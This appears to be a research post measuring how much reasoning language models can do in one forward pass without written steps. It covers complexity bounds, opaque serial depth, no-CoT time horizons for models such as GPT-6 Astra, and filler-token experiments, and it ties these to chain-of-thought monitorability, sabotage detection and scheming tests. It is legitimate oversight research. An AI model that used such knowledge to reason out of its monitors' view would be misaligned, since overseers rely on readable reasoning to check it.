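Training also doesn't find shortcuts reliably. Liu, Ash and colleagues usually reported the best of 20 attempts, and some networks got worse as training continued. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reports less success with permutations of five objects. Without written steps, the networks mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, even when training showed them the correct running result at each position but they couldn't read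 those results back as input. Written steps did help these networks, so this control separates the benefit of using the steps from the benefit of learning from more detailed examples. The two papers' results without written steps may differ partly because the networks had different numbers of layers and because Liu, Ash and colleagues chose the best of many attempts.

### A problem with no known shortcut

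Iterated squaring seems to have no method like the pairwise one. Each step squares the previous result, divides the square by a fixed number $N$, and keeps the remainder. Starting from 3 with $N = 101$, the results are 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54.

When $N = 101$, a network can take a shortcut by storing a table with the result of squaring each of the 101 possible remainders. It can combine two such tables into one that covers two squarings, and keep combining tables in pairs, just as it does with permutations. But the table needs an entry for every remainder, so no computer could store it if $N$ has 600 digits.

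Squaring a number 512 times raises it to the power $2^{512}$, and the only known way to calculate this power, in general, is to do all 512 squarings. (Anyone who knows the prime factors of $N$ can shorten a very long series, so cryptographers use an $N$ whose factors are secret.) As far as anyone knows, a model that had to do 1,024 of these squarings in one pass would need enough depth to do them all in order. With written steps, it could record each remainder and continue from there, although a 600-digit number would take many tokens.

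Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is another problem of this kind. If a method could evaluate every circuit of a given size in a depth that grows only as a power of log $n$, then every problem in P would have a similarly shallow solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P have no such solution. If they are right, adding layers in proportion to log $n$, which is enough for permutations and graph connectivity, is not enough for the hardest problems in P.

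The important question for a task is therefore whether its steps combine, not how many steps people would take to do it. People would work through a list of cup movements and a series of squarings in the same way, one at a time, but a network can do the cup movements in ten rounds. Nobody has shown where most of the tasks people give language models fall between these two cases.

### Which results rest on unproved conjectures

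A fixed-depth transformer of limited precision provably stays within TC0 when it answers in one pass. With a polynomial number of written steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P. This doesn't prove that written steps make it more powerful, because nobody has ruled out that TC0 and P are the same class. The claims that a single pass can't compose permutations, determine graph connectivity or evaluate circuits for inputs of every length also depend on unproven conjectures that complexity classes differ. But written steps provably help networks that store numbers in a fixed number of bits and round after each addition. Such a network can determine parity with written steps. In a single pass it stays within AC0, and it has long been a theorem that no circuits in AC0 can determine parity.

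*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) avoids the conjectures in another way. Its task is to follow a chain of look-ups through tables in the prompt, where the entry found in one table determines where to look in the next. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order and puts the starting point at the end, so each table comes before the information that determines which of its entries is needed. An ordinary language model can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, so it can't prepare the right entry in advance.

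Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with $L$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length to follow a chain of $L$ look-ups. With $L + 1$ layers, a very small width is enough. A transformer with only one layer can also do the task if it writes out each result as a chain of thought. The task is hard partly because the transformer cannot attend to later positions. A transformer that can do so needs only about $\log L$ layers.

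The theorem is too weak to exclude any real model, however. It says that an $L$-layer transformer fails on prompts of length $n$ if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in a layer, $d$ is the size of the vectors each one uses and $p$ is the number of bits per number. For one layer and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 2.4. For two layers it is below 1.1. The left-hand side runs into the thousands even in small models. A result that needs no conjecture thus says even less about ordinary sizes than the results that do.

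### Opaque serial depth

To apply these ideas to actual models, one needs a number for a particular network, not a rule about how it grows. Since layers are only a rough unit, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{\text{circuits } C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{length}(P)$$

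Each gate in these circuits can add, multiply or compare two ordinary numbers, or apply a simple function to one. The circuit's size can grow only as a power of the number of parameters in the network, since a much larger circuit could list the right output for every possible input.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of serial computation between points that a person can read. If every token counts as readable, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. It may be much greater in a model that passes unreadable results from one step to the next, as recurrent and latent designs can.

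They illustrate the calculation with a tiny network. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. This takes 2 steps.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
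- The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products in pairs (2 steps). This takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Units in the same layer work at the same time, so adding units to a layer increases depth only by making later sums longer. Adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 steps, and adding 8,192 takes 13.

They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The opaque serial depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, and at most 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Text length has little effect on the bound. For the largest model, it is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, so the logarithmic term adds only 340 steps even at the maximum length.

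These figures are upper bounds, because no practical method is known for finding the shallowest circuit. Any circuit that computes the right function gives a valid upper bound, and a more efficient circuit might give a smaller one. The team's automatic calculator gave 14,856 for the largest model, 27% higher than the hand calculation, because it used a less efficient circuit for the same network.

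If a task provably needed 20,000 of these steps in sequence, Gemma 3 27B couldn't do it in one forward pass. The upper bound doesn't show whether the model can do a task that needs 500. Many of the 11,662 steps are additions inside long sums, done in an order fixed by the network's design, so the total isn't a count of reasoning steps. A useful intermediate result, such as the composition of two permutations, may take several whole layers.

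The bound also depends only on the network's design, so training doesn't change it. Training has to find weights that use the available depth for the task, and it often fails to, as with the small Qwen model that Tang and Lu trained on parity.

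## How much current models can do without written steps

Researchers measure what models can do in a single forward pass by making them answer without writing any reasoning and counting how often they are right. They call this no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) ability. In late 2025, a leading model could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person three or four minutes. In September 2026, the equivalent time for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the tests contained too few hard problems to measure it well.

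### Making a model answer at once

A model with its reasoning turned off can still write its working in its answer or in the commands it sends to software tools. Researchers therefore ask for a short answer, such as a number, and mark the response wrong if any working comes before it. They often put solved examples in the prompt to show the model what they want.

Some developers don't let outsiders turn reasoning off. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro by writing the first words of the model's response and counting the answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning. Responses were limited to 20 tokens, and raising that limit made little difference. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

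The post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests of Astra at its low reasoning setting. The prompt told the model not to plan or check anything and to begin its reply with the final answer. Astra complied, and its responses contained no reasoning tokens.

### Fitting a time horizon

A model's score depends on how hard the problems are, so researchers need a common scale of difficulty. One such scale is how long a person takes to solve a problem. A model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model solves in 50% of attempts without written reasoning.

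To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of solving a task that takes people $t$ minutes, $h$ is the time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and $s$ controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems that take people 1 minute, and 20 of 100 that take people 16 minutes. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short problems and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The formula gives the odds as $(h/t)^s$. The odds fell by a factor of 16 while the time rose by a factor of 16, so $s = 1$. The odds at 1 minute are then $h$ to 1, and since the model's odds there are 4 to 1, the horizon $h$ is 4 minutes. The curve also predicts that the model will solve 67% of 2-minute problems and 33% of 8-minute problems. With more groups of problems, the curve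 usually can't match every result exactly, so software finds the values of $h$ and $s$ that make the results most likely.

The method stops working when a model solves almost every problem. The table shows the fitted horizon in four made-up cases, with 100 problems in each group.

| 1-minute problems solved | 16-minute problems solved | 16-hour problems solved | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
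| 80 | 20 | Not tested | 4 minutes |
| 98 | 96 | Not tested | About 7 years |
| 98 | 97 | Not tested | Over 350,000 years |
| 98 | 96 | 0 | About 73 minutes |

When a model does almost equally well on short and long problems, the curve of its accuracy against problem length is nearly flat and reaches 50% only at an implausibly long time. One more correct answer can then change the estimate of that time enormously. To avoid this, the researchers need problems hard enough for the model to fail.

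In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on easy competition maths without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that the model solved 45% of a set of such problems when it answered immediately, and 51% when filler tokens came before the answer.

Greenblatt had a language model estimate how long each problem would take a person, rather than timing people. If every estimate were twice the true time, the true horizon would be half the reported one. This error wouldn't affect the ratio between the horizons of two models tested on the same problems, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons in minutes.

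### Chaining facts from memory

Multi-hop questions, such as the one about the year Obama's wife was born, test whether a model can take several dependent steps in one pass. In one question, Greenblatt asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon).

A model can sometimes answer a two-step question without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name may have appeared near "United States" so often in the training data that the model connects them directly, or the model may just guess a common answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

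*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, were trained on invented facts so that they couldn't rely on memorised answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts without written reasoning. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real, which memorised answers can't explain. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may be less able to use facts from a short round of extra training than facts it has seen in many contexts.

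Greenblatt returned to real facts but combined them in unlikely ways. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because a model may treat that as another name for Andrew Johnson and so need one fewer step.

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
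| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the help of filler tokens. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. On four-hop questions, every model did about as well as chance.

Few of the models' failures came from lack of knowledge. Opus 4.5, which did worse than the older Opus 4 on these questions, got 99.7% of the steps right when asked about each one separately. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly.

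Greenblatt also tested questions that let a model recall facts in parallel. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Its accuracy fell to 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Naming an element from its atomic number is easy by itself, but the model can't do it until it has finished the addition. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty comes from having to do the steps in order. The layers that store the names of elements may come too early in the network to use the sum.

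Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt contained a table of the possible answers for each step. With the problem and tables repeated, it followed two- and three-step chains perfectly and four-step chains more than 75% of the time. A network can probably look things up in its prompt at many layers, whereas a fact stored in its weights may be available only at a few. So the low scores on multi-hop recall don't mean that a single pass can perform only two or three steps of any kind.

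Results also varied among questions of the same kind. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a question that required finding Pushkin's age at death (37), the US state that was 37th to join the union (Nebraska), and that state's flower (the goldenrod). It failed when the question used the atomic number of nickel (28) instead of Pushkin's age, which leads to Texas and the bluebonnet. Greenblatt found no strong pattern in which questions the model got right.

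### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 existing benchmarks, 31 of which ask for a short answer. On the other six, the model writes something longer, such as a program, so it may be able to do some of its working in the answer. These are some of the results on short-answer tests:

| Test | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 100% |
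| GSM1k (grade-school maths) | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition maths | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% |

In 2021, the GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues trained to give only the final answer solved 5.2% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. Astra has since scored 97% without written steps on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems that researchers wrote to check whether models had memorised GSM8K. This suggests that a single forward pass can now handle the few dependent steps in almost any grade-school problem. Written steps still made a large difference on those problems for the open models that Kurtulush tested, so results from such models don't reliably show what the strongest models need.

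Astra did badly on sudoku and KenKen, in which every number has to fit with several others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes maths problems that Astra can solve only with written reasoning, typically 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. So Astra still needs written steps for some tasks, but for far fewer tasks than earlier models did.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which made its time horizon very hard to estimate. Fitting the curve to the real short-answer results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but that curve is so flat that it also implies Astra could immediately solve about 27% of tasks that take people 96 hours, which is hard to believe.

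The post's solution was to add ten invented benchmarks, whose tasks take people 2 to 96 hours, and assume that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. The result depends on how many such benchmarks are added and how long their tasks are. The table gives the median estimate across many random resamples of the data, which can differ considerably from the best single fit.

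| Invented benchmarks, all scored zero | Median horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

The post concludes that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate was 9.2 minutes when it excluded every benchmark on which Astra's results hardly varied and included no invented benchmarks. That is probably too low, because it leaves out the tests on which Astra did best.

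A commenter asked what evidence supports the assumption of total failure, since the fitted curve doesn't predict it. The reply was that the curve is not very informative when the model solves most of the tasks, and that Astra already does badly on some short tasks, such as sudoku. Astra does seem likely to fail nearly all tasks that take people several days. The assumption that it would fail every 2-hour task is less convincing, because even the adjusted curve predicts success on about a quarter of them. The invented benchmarks may therefore make the estimate somewhat too low.

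The tasks Astra can do reliably are much shorter, and their length depends less on the invented benchmarks. Its success rate fell to 80% on tasks of about 1 minute without those benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them.

OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separately used competition maths alone to measure a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The post's estimate for Astra on competition maths alone is similar, at 24 minutes with a range of 17 to 41. This estimate is better supported than the post's estimate for all the tests together, because Astra still failed almost a quarter of the maths problems and so no invented benchmarks were needed.

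### Memorised answers

UK AISI warned that contamination may have inflated its figure, because some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data. A model that remembers the answer to a 30-minute problem doesn't need to do the work that takes a person 30 minutes. Competition problems are widely published with their solutions, so the post's estimate for maths may also be too high. Contamination could also exaggerate the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, if Astra's training data included more of the problems.

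Astra's perfect score on 1,000 chained look-ups is less likely to come from memorised answers, because a program can generate new questions of this kind. But a model can sometimes predict the end of a chain from statistical regularities, as MBaert found with long, simple calculations. The best check would be to give models new maths problems, time people on the same problems, and compare the results with those for published problems.

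### Whether the tests get the best out of a model

No-CoT tests can also underestimate a model's ability. Developers train reasoning models to write before they answer, so answering immediately is unusual for them, and small changes to the prompt can greatly affect their scores. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 no solved examples, it correctly added two recalled facts 64.7% of the time. Repeating the question five times in the prompt raised this to 84.7%.

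Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52%, compared with 31% on the ordinary set, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggested that Gemini's score fell because it is especially good at recalling who won awards, and the set of better-known facts left out questions about award winners.

The tests of Astra used a different prompt from the one used for other models and took only one answer per question. Filler tokens raised its score on competition maths by as much as 12 points, so its scores without them understate what it can do in a single pass. A developer could probably raise its scores further by training it to answer immediately. The published figures are better read as what Astra can do with a few simple prompts than as the most it can do.

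### What a minute of human time means

The time a person takes on a task doesn't measure how many serial steps a network needs, since a network can compose 1,024 permutations in ten rounds while a person would work through them one at a time. On the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable estimate, Astra's horizons ranged from about 15 seconds, for KenKen, to 2.6 hours, for spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions. Half were under 3 minutes. People probably spend much of their time on the sabotage task reading, which a transformer does in parallel across the whole text. KenKen involves little reading, but its choices constrain one another.

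A single horizon for all the tests is an average over the tasks in the suite, so adding more reading tasks would probably raise it, and adding more grid puzzles would lower it. UK AISI gives a similar caution in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* about its time horizons for cybersecurity, which include written reasoning. It says that a horizon holds for other tasks "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite".

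A 30-minute horizon on maths doesn't mean that Astra can silently do anything a person could think through in half an hour. A person with 30 minutes can make a plan, notice that it won't work and start again. A model that solves half of a set of 30-minute maths problems may instead be recalling a relevant theorem and doing a short calculation.

### Perplexity and no-CoT ability

Models may be getting better at immediate answers partly because they are getting better at predicting text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts it:

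$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and raising that chance to 50% lowers the perplexity to 2. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers reduce when they first train a model on text.

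OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the pseudonymous draganover, also collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT ability of the models built from it.

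Pretraining is partly practice at answering without written reasoning, because the model has to predict each token in a single forward pass, without writing notes first. If a textbook gives a problem and then its answer, a model that can work out the answer within that pass will predict the text better. This is a good reason to expect models with lower perplexity to do better without written steps. But these models also tend to be larger and to know more facts, so a correlation across models doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from longer calculations inside the network.

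Perplexity has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's records of how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If the link between perplexity and no-CoT ability holds, models' ability to answer immediately should now be improving faster too.

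The large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra fits that expectation, but two models can't establish a trend. Astra also reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, which would give it more serial depth per forward pass, so its 30-minute result may be weak evidence of what lower perplexity alone would do for an ordinary transformer.

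## Why extra tokens raise accuracy

Writing before answering may help a model in three ways. The model can feed an intermediate result back into its first layer and continue from there, which gives it more serial steps. The extra tokens also let it compute at more positions in parallel. Finally, the text may cue a better answer by bringing up relevant facts or setting a more careful style. All three could contribute to the same answer, but only the serial steps require the text to contain the intermediate results.

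Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the question the same and changing the text before the answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests comparing a direct answer with the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning that the researcher inserts, reasoning with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. The table gives the expected result if a single explanation accounted for the whole gain.

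| Text before the answer | Serial steps | Parallel room | Cueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning from another source | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| The same reasoning with one number changed | The answer follows the wrong number | Gain | Mostly a gain |
| Reasoning about a different problem | No gain | Gain | Gain, if the style is what helps |
| A row of dots | No gain | Gain | No gain |

The comparison also needs a baseline in which the model answers without writing out its reasoning. According to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing in the baseline of 16 of 20 published comparisons. One commercial model gained 2.7 points from written reasoning when the baseline only asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced one.

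### Width without depth

Filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, contain no information about the question, so they are the simplest way to test whether extra tokens raise accuracy by giving the model room for more parallel computation.

Adding 300 dots after a question, like lengthening any prompt, lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. In a 48-layer model, the longest path from the question to the answer is still 48 layers, whereas 300 tokens of written working could extend it to 14,400. This is true even if the model produces the dots itself, because a dot carries no result back to layer 1.

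The dots give each layer more vectors to work with. If a calculation has many independent parts, the model can do different parts at different dots and combine the results in a later layer. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* points out that this can help even with serial problems. Suppose a step takes six layers at one position but only four when the model spreads the work over several. A 48-layer network can then do 12 such steps in sequence instead of 8. Adding more dots won't allow a thirteenth step unless they shorten the steps further.

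### From no gain to 12 points

Filler tokens didn't raise accuracy in early tests on large models. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with groups of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought it had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and on some it fell slightly. They concluded that extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of written reasoning, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' findings with dots a year earlier.

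But written reasoning itself raised scores by less than 5 points, or lowered them, on seven of the eight sets, so there was little improvement to explain. The only large gain was on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where it raised the score from 28% to 43%.

The lack of benefit could mean that transformers can't use filler, or just that these models hadn't learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that training can teach a small model to use it. They gave four-layer transformers a list of short strings of digits and asked whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

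This problem suits parallel computation. One layer can add a different pair of strings at each dot, and the next layer can search the list for a third string that completes each pair. The final position then checks whether a match was found at any dot. On lists of 12 strings, the networks got 100% right with dots but only 66%, close to guessing, without them, even though the networks without dots had trained for five times as many rounds.

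The networks learned to use the dots only when trained on suitable examples. Half of their training data consisted of written solutions that listed the sum of each pair, and a network can compute each sum independently of the others. When the training data contained only dots, the networks did no better with dots than without them. When the written solutions had later steps that depended on earlier ones, the dots did not help in eight of nine training runs.

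Ordinary written reasoning is often serial in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought large models would learn to use filler tokens only if ordinary text contained enough parallel solutions. They also expected that integer addition would give large models too little to compute in parallel.

Large models have since learned to use filler tokens without special training, and arithmetic is one of the tasks where they help most. In December 2025, Greenblatt tested models on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and required them to answer immediately. Some prompts added a count from 1 to 100 after the problem, and others stated the problem ten times.

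| Model | Problem once | With a count to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

On competition maths, stating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's score by 6 points, as did counting to 300. Dots and 300 words of dummy Latin text worked about as well. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

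A reader suggested that the gain from filler might come from the prompt implying that a correct answer was important. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. When the prompt announced filler but didn't include it, the model scored 45.8%, about the same as with no filler. When the prompt included filler without announcing it, the model scored 50.4%. This is good evidence that the announcement doesn't cause the gain, at least for that model.

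Besides adding room for computation, repeating the problem may help because every word in the second copy comes after a complete statement of the problem, so the model can process it in light of the question. This could explain why repetition helped GPT-5.2 more than counting did, though the repeated problems may also have taken up more tokens. It's less clear why counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score by 21 points but raised its competition maths score from 46% to 53%.

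Filler provides only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. On the competition problems, letting Opus 4.5 use up to 12,000 reasoning tokens raised its score from 45% to 91%, while filler added only 6 points.

GPT-6 Astra gains more from filler. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports these changes from its score of 77.1% on competition maths:

| Numbers counted before the answer | Change in score (points) |
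|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 |
| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

The gain at 500 equals more than half the problems Astra had failed. On graduate-level science questions, the same amount of filler added less than 4 points. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, counting to 10 lowered the score by 14 points.

### What happens at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute while processing filler tokens. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They didn't help when placed before the question, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

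The logit lens revealed intermediate results when DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the late layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used these values by copying the cached keys and values at the filler positions from one question to another. On the systems of equations, this changed the model's answer about 35% of the time but produced the answer to the question they were copied from only 6% of the time.

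Another experiment compared filler with written working on equations in which each value depends on the one before. Without filler, the values appeared in order through successive layers at the answer position. With 25 filler dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. These results are consistent with filler adding width and written steps adding depth, but they cover a single task and rely on averages over many examples.

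Filler doesn't always raise accuracy. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds, including animal names, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers. On multiplication, the kinds that helped Qwen3-235B most with no solved examples in the prompt hurt it with ten, and vice versa. Another Qwen model, which otherwise got about 90% right, scored close to zero after lists of animals or colours, because it stopped giving short answers in the required format.

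In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading any earlier text. The accuracy gain remained, so it can't have come from the model working on the question at those positions. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention. A gain from filler therefore doesn't prove parallel work unless researchers also show that the answer depends on what the model computed at the filler positions.

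### Training on reasoning from the wrong problem

If written reasoning helps only by carrying intermediate results, reasoning about a different problem should be useless. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path came after a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. The record listed the squares A* considered, with each square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. For some models, the team shuffled the records so that each maze kept its correct path but got another maze's record.

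| Training data | Correct on new mazes of the same kind | Correct on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Paths with the right records | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Paths with records from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record before a correct path, yet they did slightly better than the models trained on correct records. As the share of shuffled records increased, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) takes this as a sign that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the tokens mean.

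The irrelevant records may have worked as filler, since they often gave the model more than a thousand extra positions. The answer in this task is also a long list of moves, and the model reads back each move before choosing the next. Unlike a model that must answer with a single number, it can therefore do much of the serial work while writing the answer, which may be why the records didn't have to supply it.

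Irrelevant text can raise the accuracy of a 380-million-parameter model trained only on mazes, but that doesn't establish that reasoning helps commercial models in the same way, because their training data is full of text in which the steps bear on the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B further on the mazes, but note that its earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

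Content mattered more on artificial grade-school maths problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on clean solutions did far better on problems longer than those in training than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled ones. Partly shuffled solutions still helped. A model trained on solutions with 30% of the sentences shuffled solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained without written solutions. These results fit the view that irrelevant text can give a model room for more computation, but longer problems require real intermediate results.

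A model can also use a finished chain of thought whose lines are out of order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports 83% accuracy from chains stripped of all their words, with the remaining lines in arbitrary order. The models still needed the numbers and the stated answer, so they may partly have been copying the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found this problem in experiments that corrupt a chain, in which the effect of the corruption depends on the answer's position. Order can still matter when a model writes a chain, even if it hardly matters when a model reads one, because the model needs the earlier results to work out the later ones.

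Making a chain of thought longer without adding content rarely raises accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared long and short versions of the same reasoning, with the same facts, operations and intermediate values, across 25 models. For most reasoning models, the two versions were about equally accurate. Where the longer version did help, the paper attributes the gain to passages that checked the work.

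### Which parts of a chain help

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how the chance of success changes as a model writes. For a problem $x$ and the part of the chain written so far, $c_{<t}$, they define the potential as

$$\mathrm{pot}(c_{<t};x) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid x,\, c_{<t})$$

To estimate a model's chance of reaching the correct answer from a given point in its reasoning chain, researchers cut the chain off there, have the model complete it 128 times, and count the correct answers. If the model succeeds in 10% of completions from the start of a paragraph and 60% from the end, then something in that paragraph got the model past a difficulty.

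They applied this to six models on the 2024 AIME. Depending on the model, between 36% and 62% of successful chains contained a sudden large rise in potential, and between 5% and 41% contained a sharp fall. In one problem about a box, the potential fell when the model tried an inequality that gave too loose a bound, then recovered when the model identified a symmetry and found the root of an equation. Some chains showed no progress until the end, where the model apparently guessed correctly.

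Some of the helpful steps would help a person too. It's hard to find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 by hand, but easy for someone who has noticed that

$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1 = (n^2+3n+1)^2$$

With $n = 28$, the answer is 869. Other large rises came from simple arithmetic that the model happened to find difficult.

Parts of a chain can also help a different model. Qwen3-0.6B solved problems it had previously failed when it was given the first 20% of a chain written by a much larger Qwen model, and chains from an OpenAI model also helped. The small model could have written as many tokens itself, so the gain must come from what the text contained. But this doesn't show whether the text helped by supplying serial steps or by cueing the model, because an insight like the one above is both an intermediate result and a hint about how to continue.

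A part of the chain may be necessary even if it has no effect on the potential, which is the model's chance of success. For example, if a model always gets a long multiplication right, writing it out doesn't change that chance, even though the answer depends on the result.

### One long chain or many short ones

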